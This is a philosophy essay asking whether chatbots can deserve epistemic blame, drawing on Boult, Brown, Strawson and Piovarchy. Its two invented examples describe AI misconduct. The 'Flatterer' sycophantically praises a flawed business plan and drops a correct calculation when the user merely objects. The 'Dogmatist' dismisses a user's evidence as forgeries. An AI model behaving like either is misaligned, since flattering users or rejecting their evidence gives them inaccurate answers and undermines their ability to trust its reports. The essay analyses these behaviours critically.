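# Can artificial systems be apt targets of epistemic blame?

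## Epistemic failings, blame and the question about machines

Epistemic blame is blame for failings of belief and inquiry, such as dogmatism, wishful thinking or carelessness with evidence, rather than for harmful acts like theft. These failings are faults in forming, keeping, revising or passing on beliefs, judged by standards of truth and evidence. Someone who blames a person for such a fault treats that person as culpable, which goes beyond thinking poorly of the fault. Philosophers have long written about blameworthy belief, but they have only recently worked out in any detail what the blaming consists in, and almost entirely with humans in mind. Whether artificial systems can be apt targets of epistemic blame is a newer question. A chatbot would be an apt target if it met the conditions for being blameworthy. If it does not meet them, people who seem to blame it may only be adjusting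 how much they rely on it.

The first of two invented chatbots, the Flatterer, receives a user's plan for a meal-delivery business. The plan shows a profit only because it counts the same customers twice, once as subscribers and once as occasional buyers. The Flatterer calls the plan excellent. The user then asks how long savings of $48,000 will last at a loss of $6,000 a month, and the Flatterer correctly answers eight months. When the user replies that this doesn't sound right, without giving a reason, the Flatterer apologizes and says the savings will last closer to a year. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user at the expense of accuracy. Real chatbots do this often enough for researchers to have measured it.

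The Dogmatist makes the opposite mistake. A user asks the chatbot for the date, and its answer is a year off. The user pastes in that morning's headlines, then the text of a train ticket. The chatbot insists on its original date each time and eventually suggests that the headlines are forgeries.

Suppose that nothing else happens in either case. The Flatterer's user thinks better of the business and loses no money, and the Dogmatist's user catches the train. If either user were harmed, people would have ordinary moral grounds for complaint. Verbs like "insists" and "calls" describe the text on the screen, since whether a chatbot believes or asserts anything is in dispute.

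### Judging a belief bad and blaming someone for it

Cameron Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame* (2021) starts from two human cases. An employer relies on socio-economic stereotypes to judge how well an employee works, and a friend gets all his political beliefs from his Facebook feed. An onlooker could judge these beliefs badly founded without blaming anyone, as a teacher does when marking a sum wrong. Epistemic blame involves reproaching the employer or the friend for believing on such a basis.

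According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that some criticism merely grades a person, as a shopper grades apples. A referee may write that a young philosopher's prose is poor, for example, without blaming anyone for it. For Smart, blame also implies that the person is responsible. But even that may not be enough for blame, because it seems possible to judge someone culpable without feeling any inclination to blame them. The encyclopedia's example is a criminal who knows that his partner's crime is wrong and admires how skilfully the partner carried it out.

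Finding a fault, finding someone culpable for it, and blaming them for it are three different things. Boult's *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame* (2020) explains the last with a comparison borrowed from the moral philosopher R. Jay Wallace. Someone can judge opera valuable without caring whether they ever hear any, whereas a person who values opera looks forward to it and minds missing it. Blaming someone differs from judging them blameworthy in roughly the same way, because the blamer is engaged by the failing. Philosophers disagree about what this engagement is. It could be an emotion, a frustrated desire or, on Boult's own account, a revision of one's relationship with the other person as a believer and informant.

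Not all blame for a belief is epistemic. In Boult's survey, Tara comes to believe, out of weariness with the world, that there is no point in respecting other people's feelings. Her sister blames her for merely thinking this, and the blame looks moral. *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?* (2023), a Cardiff University post based on the work of the philosopher Adam Piovarchy, gives an example of epistemic blame. An uncle finds parts of the QAnon conspiracy theory interesting to think about. His relatives can blame him for taking it seriously on the evidence he has now, even if they aren't worried that he will act on it and the belief never leads to anything.

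Epistemic blame also doesn't have to target a belief. Boult's survey allows it to target an assertion, an inference or a way of inquiring. For example, a colleague who looks into Prince Harry's love life by reading only unreliable tabloids has gone wrong before reaching any conclusion. The survey does not discuss machines, but the point applies to them. Someone who argues that the Flatterer is not an apt target of epistemic blame because it has no beliefs would also have to address what it does with evidence and what it tells people.

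### Excuses and exemptions

Two people may hold the same false belief, one through wishful thinking and the other because a careful liar deceived him. Only the wishful thinker looks blameworthy. The deceived man has an excuse, which removes blame for one failing but leaves him open to blame for others. An exemption takes something out of the class of things that can be blamed at all.

*Excusing Prospective Agents* (Boult 2016) follows the epistemologist Clayton Littlejohn in applying the distinction between excuses and exemptions to belief. A demon makes all of Dave's beliefs about the world around him false, however much evidence he has. Dave believes he has hands because he seems to see them. Jim has had a severe stroke and mistakes any cup of coffee put in front of him for a bowl of soup. Neither man is to blame. Dave is using his reason well in a hopeless situation, and on Littlejohn's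 view this is why he is excused. Jim shows no such excellence, and it is natural to call him exempt.

Littlejohn's scheme goes back to P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the essay behind much of the modern discussion of blame. Strawson divided the things people say on behalf of someone who has caused an injury into two groups. Some, such as "He didn't know" and "he was pushed", offer the injured person a reason to see the injury differently while still seeing whoever caused it as a fully responsible agent. Others, such as "He's only a child" and "his mind has been systematically perverted", offer a reason to see the agent differently.

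Strawson's distinction between excuses and exemptions was meant for people, but it also applies to the Dogmatist. Suppose a search tool had given the chatbot a page with the wrong date on it. If chatbots can be blamed at all, that sounds like an excuse for its first answer. Someone might instead defend the chatbot by pointing to the muddled text its makers trained it on. This also sounds like an excuse, but it is closer to Strawson's case of the perverted mind than to his case of the man who was pushed, so it tends towards exemption. The defence "It's only a program" is an outright exemption.

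The encyclopedia's entry on blame treats earthquakes and mosquitoes as clearly exempt from blame, and children and psychopaths as harder cases. It reports wide agreement that a candidate for blame must be able to reflect, reason and carry out a decision about how to behave. Having beliefs and goals of some minimal kind, and acting on them, may not be enough. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, are willing to grant that many existing AI systems have this minimal capacity. They point out that toddlers and many animals have it too, and leave open whether any of these can be blameworthy.

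Boult imagines Junior, a child of about three, who sees a convincing fake apple in the fruit basket and believes it is an apple. Excusing Junior in Littlejohn's sense would credit him with a maturity of reason he lacks, while exempting him would make it hard to see why anyone would bother to teach him. Boult proposes instead that adults treat Junior as a prospective agent, holding him responsible in order to make him a responsible person. Boult does not extend this proposal to chatbots. They also go through what is called training, but the comparison depends on whether a user's reproaches affect a chatbot in anything like the way a parent's affect a child.

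### Two attitudes, and two ways of depending on a source

Strawson's deeper contrast is between the participant attitude and the objective attitude towards other people. The participant attitude is the stance of someone involved in a relationship, and it includes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are responses to the good or ill will that others show. If a man treads on someone's hand, the pain may be the same whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but only the contempt is likely to provoke full resentment. To take the objective attitude is to see a person as something to manage, treat, train or avoid. Someone who takes it can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment. Strawson also thought that someone whose attitude is wholly objective cannot reason with the other person and can at most pretend to.

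That last remark makes it hard to classify chatbots quickly. The Dogmatist's user pastes in headlines as *evidence*, and offering evidence looks like reasoning with something. A defender of the objective attitude has to say that the user is pretending, or is steering a machine with text that has the form of an argument. Both descriptions are possible, but the user's own frame of mind can't decide between them. People can lose their temper with a printer, and, as Strawson noticed, they can also view a normal adult clinically, to escape the strains of involvement or out of curiosity. So neither a user's anger nor an engineer's calm debugging shows whether the chatbot is a fit object of anger.

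A similar contrast separates relying on a source of information from trusting it. To rely on something is to act or believe on the supposition that it will perform well, without expecting that it owes anyone anything. Epistemic trust is reliance on a source's word together with the normative expectation that the source will take due care over the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust in general as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what the factor is. One mark of trust, which the entry takes from Annette Baier, is that it can be betrayed. A broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but not betray them. Some philosophers instead think that to trust people is just to judge the risk of relying on them low, and on their view there is little difference between trusting an adviser and trusting the clock.

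Where chatbots fall is unclear, partly because they are unusual sources. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. If the Flatterer's user only relied on it, relying on it less is like buying a new clock. More has gone wrong if the user trusted it, though people can trust things that were never fit for trust.

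### Being blameworthy and being useful to blame

People who say a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour mean only that it caused the damage. In that sense the Flatterer is obviously to blame for its bad answers. The serious confusion is between deserving blame and being useful to blame. A teacher who scolds an innocent pupil may well quieten the class, but the pupil is still innocent. Some philosophers defend blame by its good effects on behaviour, and Strawson imagines a critic objecting that such effects are not even the right sort of basis for the practice as people understand it. Altehenger and Menges accept that whether a system is blameworthy and whether it makes sense to blame it are distinct questions. They think an AI system could be blameworthy even if blaming it made no sense, or the reverse.

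### How a chatbot is made and what users can do to it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, describe as a system trained on a massive body of text from the Web. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers and assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the piece that really came next, by lowering the average of −log *p* for that piece across the text. The resulting model can continue a text in the manner of its sources, whether or not those sources were right. Developers then train it on human ratings, for which raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to give each answer a score *r*, commonly so that the chance of raters preferring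 answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. They now also use other signals, such as ratings by AI models and tasks with checkable solutions, but the formula itself does not distinguish an answer that raters liked because it was right from one they liked because it was pleasant.

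Users can respond to a chatbot's failure in three main ways. They can correct it, which adds the correction to the text the model is continuing and may change its next replies. The model's underlying numbers usually stay the same, though, and a new conversation begins without the correction unless the product stores notes between sessions. Users can also rate an answer, usually with a thumbs up or down. The company may use these ratings in later training, where one user's rating is combined with many others and may influence a successor model. Finally, users can stop using the chatbot, in which case the company loses a customer but the model doesn't change. A parent's reproach stays with Junior, whereas a user's reproach strongly affects the Flatterer for a few minutes and then has only a weak, indirect effect.

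### The possible answers

There are five possible answers, and some are compatible. For example, one could hold that precaution is the only appropriate response to the chatbot and that the company that built it deserves the blame.

- Blame can fit the system. The nearest published argument concerns moral blame for unjustified harm: Altehenger et al. argue that the behaviour of some AI systems can manifest a quality of will, meaning what an agent's conduct shows about what it cares about, and that the systems can be blameworthy for it. To extend this to the Flatterer, one would have to claim that it cares too little about the truth.
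- The response is only precaution. Heil (2025), in *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, describes a woman who stops taking financial advice from a colleague because he consults a fortune-teller before buying stocks. Heil argues that such a withdrawal of trust protects people from an unreliable informant and does not presuppose that the informant is culpable. If that is right about colleagues, it is easy to say about chatbots.
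- Blaming is useful whether or not it fits. Altehenger and Menges defend a modest version, on which the good effects of blame give people some reason to extend it to AI systems, a reason that others may outweigh.
- Blame belongs to people and companies. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no one can hold a machine to account for the epistemic value of its outputs, and that these can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.
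- There is no epistemic blame for anyone. Some of the sceptics whom Boult's survey lists think that blame is simply a moral concept. If they are right, a human adviser who praised the same business plan and gave way to the same frown would escape epistemic blame as completely as the Flatterer does, though people could still criticise the advice and might have moral grounds for blaming the adviser.

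## Blame as emotion or frustrated desire, and doubts that epistemic blame exists

If a human adviser praises a bad business plan, anyone can tell him he made a mistake. Whether anyone can also blame him epistemically depends on what blame adds to that criticism. Pamela Hieronymi's much-quoted answer is that blame has a "sting", a "force" and a "depth" that grading lacks. But a lot of criticism of other people's beliefs has no sting. In *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*, Boult imagines judging that Bob has no justification for believing that there are 799 motes of dust on his desk. Few people would feel anything towards Bob for this. Boult calls this the problem of cool judgement. If blame is heated and criticism of beliefs is mostly cool, perhaps nobody really blames anyone for a belief as such.

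R. Jay Wallace's theory of moral blame makes the problem harder. Wallace thinks that moral norms concern how people treat one another, so caring about morality means minding whether others show us regard, and we mind by feeling resentment and indignation. But a man who is sure his scratch card will win because he hasn't won for ages has reasoned badly without disrespecting anyone. Theories that leave out resentment have the same problem. Angela Smith connects blame with protest at being wronged, and Hieronymi connects it with a judgement that someone has shown ill will, but the man with the scratch card has neither wronged anyone nor shown anyone ill will.

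### Blame as an emotion

According to Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame*, until recently most epistemologists assumed an emotional view of blame, though few argued for it. On this view, one person epistemically blames another if she judges that he has culpably violated an epistemic norm, such as following the evidence, and feels resentment, indignation or something similar towards him as a result.

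Nottelmann, in *Blameworthy Belief*, describes a scale of punishments from mild resentment to prison, and thinks that epistemic blameworthiness can justify at least the mild kind. Conor McHugh writes that people "blame and even resent" others for foolish or hasty beliefs on important matters, though he may not think blame and resentment are the same thing, since he mentions them separately. Rettler (2018), in *In defense of doxastic blame*, describes blamers as holding people responsible for their beliefs by feeling resentment or indignation toward others, or guilt about their own beliefs.

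Brown (2018), in *What is epistemic blame?*, rejects this view but gives a good example for it. A lover decides on thin evidence that his partner has had an affair, and the partner may well resent this and want an apology. But the partner also seems to have a moral complaint, and in examples without one, such as the scratch card, the resentment is missing too. Magalotti asks whether the coolness of epistemic criticism threatens the idea of epistemic blameworthiness. It seems to if blame requires emotions like resentment. George Sher doubts that even moral blame requires such emotions, since people blame the long dead, or a burglar they read about in the paper, without feeling much.

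Defenders of epistemic blame can appeal to milder emotions. In *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, Piovarchy counts disappointment, frustration, and anger without any wish for retribution as forms of epistemic blame.

These accounts have consequences for chatbots, although none of them is about chatbots. If resentment responds to good or ill will, as Strawson thought, its target must have a will of some kind. A human adviser who changes "eight months" to "closer to a year" because his client frowned has put being liked ahead of the client's interest in the truth, and the client could resent that. A man who won't accept today's date is exasperating, but there is less to resent. So resentment suits flattery better than dogmatism, at least among humans. It would fit the Flatterer only if the chatbot could care whether its user gets the truth. Training towards answers that raters liked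 can explain the flattery without that capacity, although it doesn't rule it out.

People get frustrated even with jammed printers, so on the emotional view frustration counts as blame only when it comes from a judgement of culpability. Similarly, Brink and Nelkin (2024) take the core of all blame to be an aversive attitude based on the belief that the target is blameworthy. On both views, a user who is merely frustrated with the Dogmatist is not blaming it.

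Rettler also argues that a believer is open to blame only if they have a certain kind of control, the capacity to carry out an intention to reflect in a way that improves their beliefs. Sensitivity to reasons and appreciation of them are both necessary, she argues, but neither is enough. Some chatbots can write out a check of the evidence before they answer and then answer better, which is at least the outward part of this capacity. The Dogmatist, as described, shows no sign even of that. The Flatterer does change its answer, but in response to a doubt for which the user gave no reason. In either case, an observer would still have to establish that the system intended to reflect and had a belief for the reflection to improve.

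### Blame as a frustrated desire

Brown's account of epistemic blame doesn't require resentment. She adapts Sher's theory of moral blame, and her main example is Maud, a character borrowed from the epistemologist Laurence BonJour. Maud is clairvoyant, and her power leads her to believe that the President is in New York. She has no evidence that she has the power and plenty of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible, and the television is showing apparently live pictures of the President in Washington. Maud understands what this evidence supports but dismisses it. Her friends get angry and ask how she can be so stupid, but they don't punish her, and it would be odd for them to demand an apology.

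On Brown's account, the friends epistemically blame Maud if:

- they believe that she has "believed badly", which is Brown's term for violating an epistemic norm without excuse;
- they desire that she had not believed badly;
- this belief and desire together dispose them to react in ways typical of blame, for example by getting angry or rebuking her.

Sher explains how a desire could lead to a rebuke. People who don't get what they want tend to feel bad, voice the desire and pursue a related goal they can still reach. Maud's friends can't undo her dismissal of the television pictures, but they can rebuke her to try to make her appreciate the evidence now. This also explains why nobody wants an apology. Maud has ignored evidence rather than anyone's interests, so she need only admit the fault and take steps to avoid repeating it.

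Brown explains the coolness of epistemic blame by letting the desire vary in strength. The account requires only that whoever blames a person for a belief wants, at that time, that the person had not believed badly. It doesn't require people to want everyone to believe well about everything. Someone selling a house, for example, would rather the buyer had no true beliefs about the lowest price she will accept. If people's desire that others believe well is usually weaker than their desire that others behave decently, that would explain why epistemic blame is rarer and milder than moral blame.

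Smith's main objection to Sher, which also applies to Brown, is that someone can have the desire without blaming. A mother may judge her son blameworthy for a crime, wish he hadn't committed it, and respond only by loving him more. Brown answers that a mother with no disposition to anger or reproach fails the third condition and so isn't blaming her son. But this leaves unclear why the same belief and desire lead to blame in one person and sorrow in another. Boult (2023), in *The Significance of Epistemic Blame*, thinks something further must explain the difference.

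In the reverse case, a manager blames an employee for stealing and is delighted to have grounds to sack him. Brown says that the manager either has a weak desire that the theft had not happened or is only pretending to blame him. The second option is hard to accept if the manager is sincerely indignant.

All the conditions on Brown's list concern the mind of the person doing the blaming. For the blame to be apt, the target must actually have believed badly, which requires a belief, a norm that the belief violates, and the lack of an excuse. The target also needs some ability to avoid the mistake. Brown compares two people who fall for the same fallacy. One has the intelligence and training to avoid it, while the other has never learned about it and couldn't spot it herself. Brown thinks an angry rebuke would be fair only to the able reasoner, even if it would improve the other one's thinking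 too.

By these standards, the Dogmatist looks much like Maud, because it has strong evidence of the date and explains that evidence away. But Maud can appreciate what the television pictures show, and nobody can tell from the Dogmatist's replies alone whether it can weigh a morning's headlines against a date left over from its training. If it can't, it is closer to the reasoner who couldn't have spotted the fallacy.

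The Flatterer seems more able, since it has just divided $48,000 by $6,000 and got eight, but it is hard to find a bad belief in its case. A human adviser who says "closer to a year" to please a client may still believe that the answer is eight months, in which case the fault is in what he said and not in what he believes. Brown's account would have to cover assertions as well as beliefs to fit him, let alone the Flatterer.

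### Wishing that a machine had done better

Suppose the Dogmatist's user wishes the chatbot had got the date right and types an angry reply. If this were enough for blame, people would also be blaming their clocks and printers, and Brown's account would look far too broad. Boult raises a similar worry about wildfires, which people wish had never happened but don't blame.

The account isn't quite that broad. Brown's account requires a desire that the target had not violated a norm without excuse, and this user only wants the right date, just as the owner of a slow clock only wants the right time. A different user might think the Dogmatist culpable, wish that it hadn't been, and scold it for that reason. That user meets all the conditions and is blaming the chatbot. This result is acceptable, since people also blame scapegoats, who are innocent. The desire helps to show that people can blame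 machines, but not that machines are apt targets.

Brown's definition still has a gap. A deceived person has an excuse and a slow clock doesn't, so if epistemic norms somehow applied to the clock, it would violate them "without excuse". The obvious repair is to also require that the target not be exempt. But then whether a chatbot is an apt target depends on whether epistemic norms apply to it and whether it can follow them, not on the blamer's desire.

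### Whether evaluation already does the work

Piovarchy sets out and tries to answer the arguments of Smartt, a sceptic about epistemic blame. Smartt doubts that the desire Brown describes can give criticism any sting. Smartt can wish that the emperor Caligula had lived a better life without blaming him, so a weak desire seems to add nothing. A strong desire might, but people seldom have strong desires about other people's beliefs as such. For example, Smartt doesn't blame the philosopher David Lewis, who confessed to having believed that a certain street ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

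Smartt's broader charge is that epistemic blame is idle. He starts from Sinan Dogramaci's account of what epistemic evaluations are for. To say that Bel knows where the prime minister is marks Bel as someone to defer to on the matter. To call her belief irrational warns other people off, and it also puts pressure on Bel to do better. Those who believe in epistemic blame give it much the same jobs, adjusting how far people trust one another and encouraging them to follow epistemic norms. If ordinary evaluation already does both, Smartt argues, there is no reason to suppose that a special kind of blame exists as well. (He adds that people rightly lower their trust in believers who have an excuse, and so without blaming them.)

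Piovarchy replies that the same reasoning would also eliminate moral blame. Calling someone callous puts pressure on them too, yet hardly anyone concludes that moral blame adds nothing. Even if evaluation could in principle serve the same purpose as blame, it might not do so well enough alone. Piovarchy also thinks that evaluating and blaming are separate in practice. It makes sense to say of a colleague "he's too irrational to rely on, but I don't blame him", and it is possible to blame someone without ever evaluating them in public. Smartt could answer the second point by saying that unspoken blame is just an unspoken evaluation, but the remark about the colleague is harder for him to explain.

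On the case of Lewis and his street, Piovarchy distinguishes how often people blame from when blame is fitting. Someone tired of politics may feel nothing about the latest scandal, but the politicians are no less blameworthy. This seems right, so Smartt's indifference to Lewis proves little.

Smartt's remaining objection is that Brown's account produces too many kinds of blame. Anyone can believe that a friend has violated a norm of prudence or taste and wish that he hadn't. If that gives rise to prudential and aesthetic blame, Piovarchy sees no reason why there wouldn't also be office furniture blame. He concedes that Brown has no good answer. His own answer is that blame upholds only authoritative norms, which are those that a community recognises as important and expects its members to live up to. This fits his view that the point of blame is to make people responsive to such norms. Epistemic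 norms qualify as authoritative because communities depend on their members for information.

Communities also increasingly depend on chatbots for information, but they have long depended on thermometers, and nobody thinks a thermometer falls short of an expectation in the relevant sense. On Piovarchy's account, a violation must reflect badly on the target as an agent, and a target has an excuse if it lacked the capacity to believe the right thing for the right reasons. The Flatterer's first answer about the savings was correct, which is some evidence that it could get the right answer, but this doesn't settle whether it got that answer for the right reasons or believed it at all.

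### Moral blame or only a bad mark

Matheson and Milam, in *The Case against Non-Moral Blame*, accept that people blame others for missed penalties, poor conducting and stupid moves in board games, but they argue that non-moral blame is never morally permissible. They reply to its defenders that blame in such cases is permissible only when there is something morally wrong with what the person did, and that if the failure really is non-moral, people may grade it but not blame anyone for it.

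Matheson and Milam remove the moral features from an example one at a time. Dave sells a customer badly made shoes, which give her blisters and ruin her holiday, and she is angry. Suppose instead that she gets no blisters and had no plans to ruin. She may still be angry, because Dave has sold her a bad product. Now suppose that he gave her two pairs, only one of them shoddy, and let her return whichever she liked less. The shoddy pair is as badly made as before, but Matheson and Milam think anger at Dave is no longer appropriate.

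Matheson and Milam make the same point about two scientists who commit the same careless error in tracking an asteroid. One works for NASA and puts the whole planet in danger, while the other is taking a physics exam and should lose marks. They argue from the principle that people are blameworthy only for failing to meet an obligation, and they could find no obligations that aren't moral. A professional may take on a duty to reason carefully, but if he then reasons carelessly, his wrong is breaking an agreement.

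Piovarchy reverses the method by imagining philosophers who think that all justified blame is non-moral. They note that murderers often reason hastily and that corpses are ugly, and they ask for an example of a wrong without any such features. Few examples would qualify, and the philosophers could easily report that blame seemed unwarranted in those. The NASA scientist deserves more blame than the exam candidate, but that does not mean the candidate deserves none, just as thieves are not blameless because killing is worse.

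The reply is effective against the examples, but it doesn't establish that the exam candidate is blameworthy. For further support, Piovarchy appeals to how people understand their own reactions. A footballer who apologises after missing a penalty apologises for missing it, not for some moral offence. This puts some burden on the sceptics to explain the practice away, although Matheson and Milam already think much of it is a mistake.

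The two chatbot cases involve little practical harm that has to be set aside, since nobody in them loses money or misses a train. Matheson and Milam could mark down the Flatterer's second answer about the savings, as they do with the physics exam. One of their objections to non-moral blame, that it harms the people who receive it, carries over less well, because shouting at something that feels nothing does it no such harm. Their argument about obligations still applies, since it is hard to see how a chatbot could have epistemic obligations if human reasoners have none.

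### What would follow for machines

If the sceptics are right that epistemic blame does not exist, then nobody can be a target of it, including chatbots, whether or not they have beliefs or understand evidence.

Users would have to give up very little if they accepted Matheson and Milam's view. Matheson and Milam allow people to judge a performance substandard, to be displeased with it, to say so, and to stay away from the next one. Users could therefore still correct a chatbot, give its answer a thumbs down or switch to another product.

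Of the two jobs that Smartt assigns to evaluation, one would carry over to chatbots better than the other. Warning other people not to ask the Dogmatist for the date works just as it would with an unreliable friend. Pressure to do better works on a friend who takes the criticism to heart, but its effect on a chatbot may last no longer than the conversation unless the developers act on the criticism.

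Moral blame would survive, and nothing in the case against epistemic blame settles whether a chatbot could be a target of that.

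## Blame as the revision of an epistemic relationship

Cameron Boult was at first sceptical of epistemic blame. In the preface to his 2024 book *Epistemic Blame*, he recalls drafting a paper called "Against Epistemic Blame" and another arguing that epistemic relationships do not exist. In the book he defends both epistemic blame and epistemic relationships. He changed his mind after thinking about how much people rely on one another for basic information, and how much they expect of one another as sources of it.

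Boult presents a puzzle about epistemic blame. The more a response looks like blame, the less it seems to suit a badly founded belief, and vice versa. He thinks emotional accounts make blame too heated for the epistemic case, and Brown's desire account doesn't distinguish it enough from evaluation. He proposes instead that people who blame someone epistemically revise their relationship with that person.

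Boult's main example comes from the television comedy *The Office*. Dwight decides, with no evidence, that his coworkers are conspiring to get him fired, and he asks Jim to join a secret alliance against them. Jim doesn't think Dwight has done anything morally wrong, but he sighs, asks how Dwight could think such a thing, and stops trusting what Dwight says about office politics. Boult locates the blame in this loss of trust and the judgement behind it, so Jim could blame Dwight without sighing.

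### Scanlon's model

Boult adapts the theory of moral blame in T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Scanlon uses "relationship" in a somewhat technical sense, to mean the intentions, expectations and attitudes that people have about how to act and feel towards one another. Each kind of relationship has a normative ideal, which is the set of intentions and expectations that would make a relationship of that kind a good one. Good friends, for example, intend to keep each other's confidences and to help each other more than they would help just anyone, and they expect the same in return.

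In *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*, Boult imagines that his friend Terrence promises to collect him from the airport but never turns up. Terrence has no good excuse, so Boult judges that Terrence's attitude towards him falls short of the ideal of friendship. On Scanlon's theory, to judge this is to judge Terrence blameworthy. To blame him, Boult must also revise the friendship in a way that fits the judgement, perhaps by no longer relying on Terrence's promises or, in a bad enough case, by ending the friendship. He may also feel resentment, but the theory doesn't require it.

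Boult denies that an elderly mother is blaming her son if she arranges some backup care in case he lets her down, because the ideal doesn't require a son to be perfectly reliable.

R. Jay Wallace and Susan Wolf object that Scanlon's theory is too cool and, in Wallace's phrase, "leaves the blame out of blame". Boult takes no position on whether they are right about moral blame, but he welcomes the coolness in an account of epistemic blame. Adam Piovarchy, replying to Boult's book and papers in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, says that a single account of both kinds of blame would be preferable to a separate one for each.

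### The general epistemic relationship

An epistemic relationship, for Boult, is made up of the intentions, expectations and attitudes that people have towards one another as believers, informants and inquirers. The most basic one is the general epistemic relationship, which holds between all members of an epistemic community, including two strangers at a bus stop. In *Standing to Epistemically Blame* (2021), Boult states part of its ideal for any two members A and B. X is any intellectual act, and Y is whatever epistemic standard applies to it:

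- A intends to meet Y in every X of A's own, unless A has good reason not to.
- A expects B to meet Y in every X of B's, unless B has good reason not to.
- B intends to meet Y in every X of B's own, unless B has good reason not to.
- B expects A to meet Y in every X of A's, unless A has good reason not to.

An intellectual act is any attempt to exercise an epistemic competence. Examples are forming a belief by looking, keeping a belief through memory, and asserting something through an ability to assert truths reliably. Boult leaves Y open so that people with different theories of good believing can use the account.

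Members also intend to trust one another's word unless they have good reason not to, and they expect others to deserve this trust and return it. For Boult, epistemic trust involves only confidence that someone is a reliable source and willingness to rely on them as one. In his account, the demand that a source take due care comes from members' expectations of one another.

Dwight impairs the relationship by believing in the conspiracy without evidence, which falls short of what Jim expects of him. Jim then judges that Dwight has impaired it, though he need not think of it in those terms; thinking Dwight reckless or stupid is enough. Finally, Jim revises his intention to trust Dwight. Boult represents this as a change in the range of office matters on which Jim takes Dwight's word. If *d*₁ is the set of facts about the boss's interests, *d*₂ the facts about their colleague Pam's, *d*₃ the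 facts about the plans to downsize, and so on, then the range shrinks from ⟨*d*₁ … *dₙ*⟩ to an empty set. Jim may still trust Dwight on other subjects.

As Heil reports, Boult's book first defines epistemic blame as modifying one's epistemic relationship with someone in a way that fits one's judgement that they are epistemically blameworthy. This definition is too broad, because someone might think that the fitting response to a friend absorbed in conspiracy videos was curiosity or extra kindness, and few people would call that blame. Boult therefore considers requiring that the modification be negative, but Heil thinks this requirement looks ad hoc.

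Because the account requires a judgement of blameworthiness, someone who lowers her expectations only because a friend turns out to know less than she had thought isn't blaming the friend. In other cases there seems to be a judgement but no revision. A man whose husband forgets their anniversary flowers for the seventh year running may have no expectations left to lower. Boult replies that the man can still blame his husband by reaffirming the low expectations he already has.

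Epistemic blame requires very little revision of the relationship. Suppose a shopper sees a supermarket cashier do something intellectually careless, judges that the cashier has fallen short, and trusts him slightly less. Boult accepts that this counts as epistemic blame, although he admits that might seem extreme.

### Why Boult prefers it to Brown's account

Besides the objection about blame and sorrow, *The Significance of Epistemic Blame* contains an epistemic case similar to that of the manager who is delighted to sack a thief. Tim enjoys it when his old roommate and rival Bob falls for another tabloid story, but rebukes him anyway. Boult doesn't need to attribute to Tim a hidden desire that Bob had believed better, because Tim can trust Bob less while being happy for the relationship to stay impaired.

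Boult also thinks his account explains better than Brown's why epistemic blame varies. A teacher blames her student for inferring that he will probably meet a celebrity soon from the fact that he never has before. She may expect him to learn more slowly, and may feel a little less enthusiastic about his progress. A scientist who blames a colleague for lazily missing evidence has different expectations to revise. Boult doubts that Brown can explain this difference by the strength of a desire alone. Brown could reply that teachers and scientists also rebuke people differently, but Boult's account has the advantage of explaining why.

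### Where the expectations come from

People can expect unreasonable things of one another, so Boult has to show that Jim is entitled to expect better thinking from Dwight. For this he relies on the epistemologist Sandy Goldberg, who distinguishes predictive expectations, which are forecasts, from normative ones, which are a kind of demand. A teacher can expect homework from a pupil in the normative sense while predicting that the pupil won't hand it in.

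Goldberg argues that some practices would break down unless people had normative expectations of one another, and that people are entitled to these expectations if the practice is legitimate. Patients, for example, are entitled to expect their family doctor to keep up with the leading medical journals. If they didn't expect a doctor to be reasonably well informed, it would be unclear why they relied on one.

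The same reasoning is supposed to cover people with no professional tie. Everyone constantly relies on what others tell them, for instance about where to find the nearest gas station. Life without this help would be cumbersome and even dangerous, so relying on it is practically rational, and Goldberg concludes that the practice is legitimate. Relying on people's word involves expecting their thinking to meet certain standards, so members of an epistemic community are entitled to expect one another to meet them.

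### Whose business a bad belief is

These entitlements also help Boult with a problem about standing to blame. Many moral philosophers accept a "business condition", on which people may blame someone only for wrongs that are in some sense their business. Angela Smith gives the example of a party guest who hears a stranger belittling his own wife. The guest can rightly disapprove, but an explicit reproach would be meddling. Philippe Chuard and Nicholas Southwood write that "how we run our epistemic lives is not others' business". If that is true and the business condition holds, nobody has the standing to blame anyone else epistemically.

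Boult replies that Dwight's belief is Jim's business because it falls short of expectations that Jim is entitled to have. This seems to make everyone's thinking everyone else's business, so the condition excludes nobody. Boult answers that standing comes in degrees. A stranger who gives bad directions and a family doctor who ignores the journals both let people down, but the doctor's patient has standing for a different form of blame because their relationship involves more specific expectations. This answer is reasonable for anyone who accepts Goldberg's argument. Chuard and Southwood presumably would not accept that argument, since they deny that other people's expectations usually matter to how someone ought to think.

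Chatbot users would easily meet the business condition, since they asked the questions and the answers are for them. They might fail other conditions on standing. Moral philosophers often say that hypocrites lack the standing to blame, and Cunningham argues in *Epistemically Hypocritical Blame* (2024) that hypocrisy has an epistemic form too. A user who never checks anything may lack the standing to blame a chatbot for carelessness.

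### The case for including chatbots

Boult developed his account for people, and the extension to chatbots here is not his. But he offers a method for extending it to new kinds of relationship, which is to identify the relationship, state the epistemic intentions and expectations that its ideal includes, explain what revising them would involve, and, if possible, show why the parties are entitled to them.

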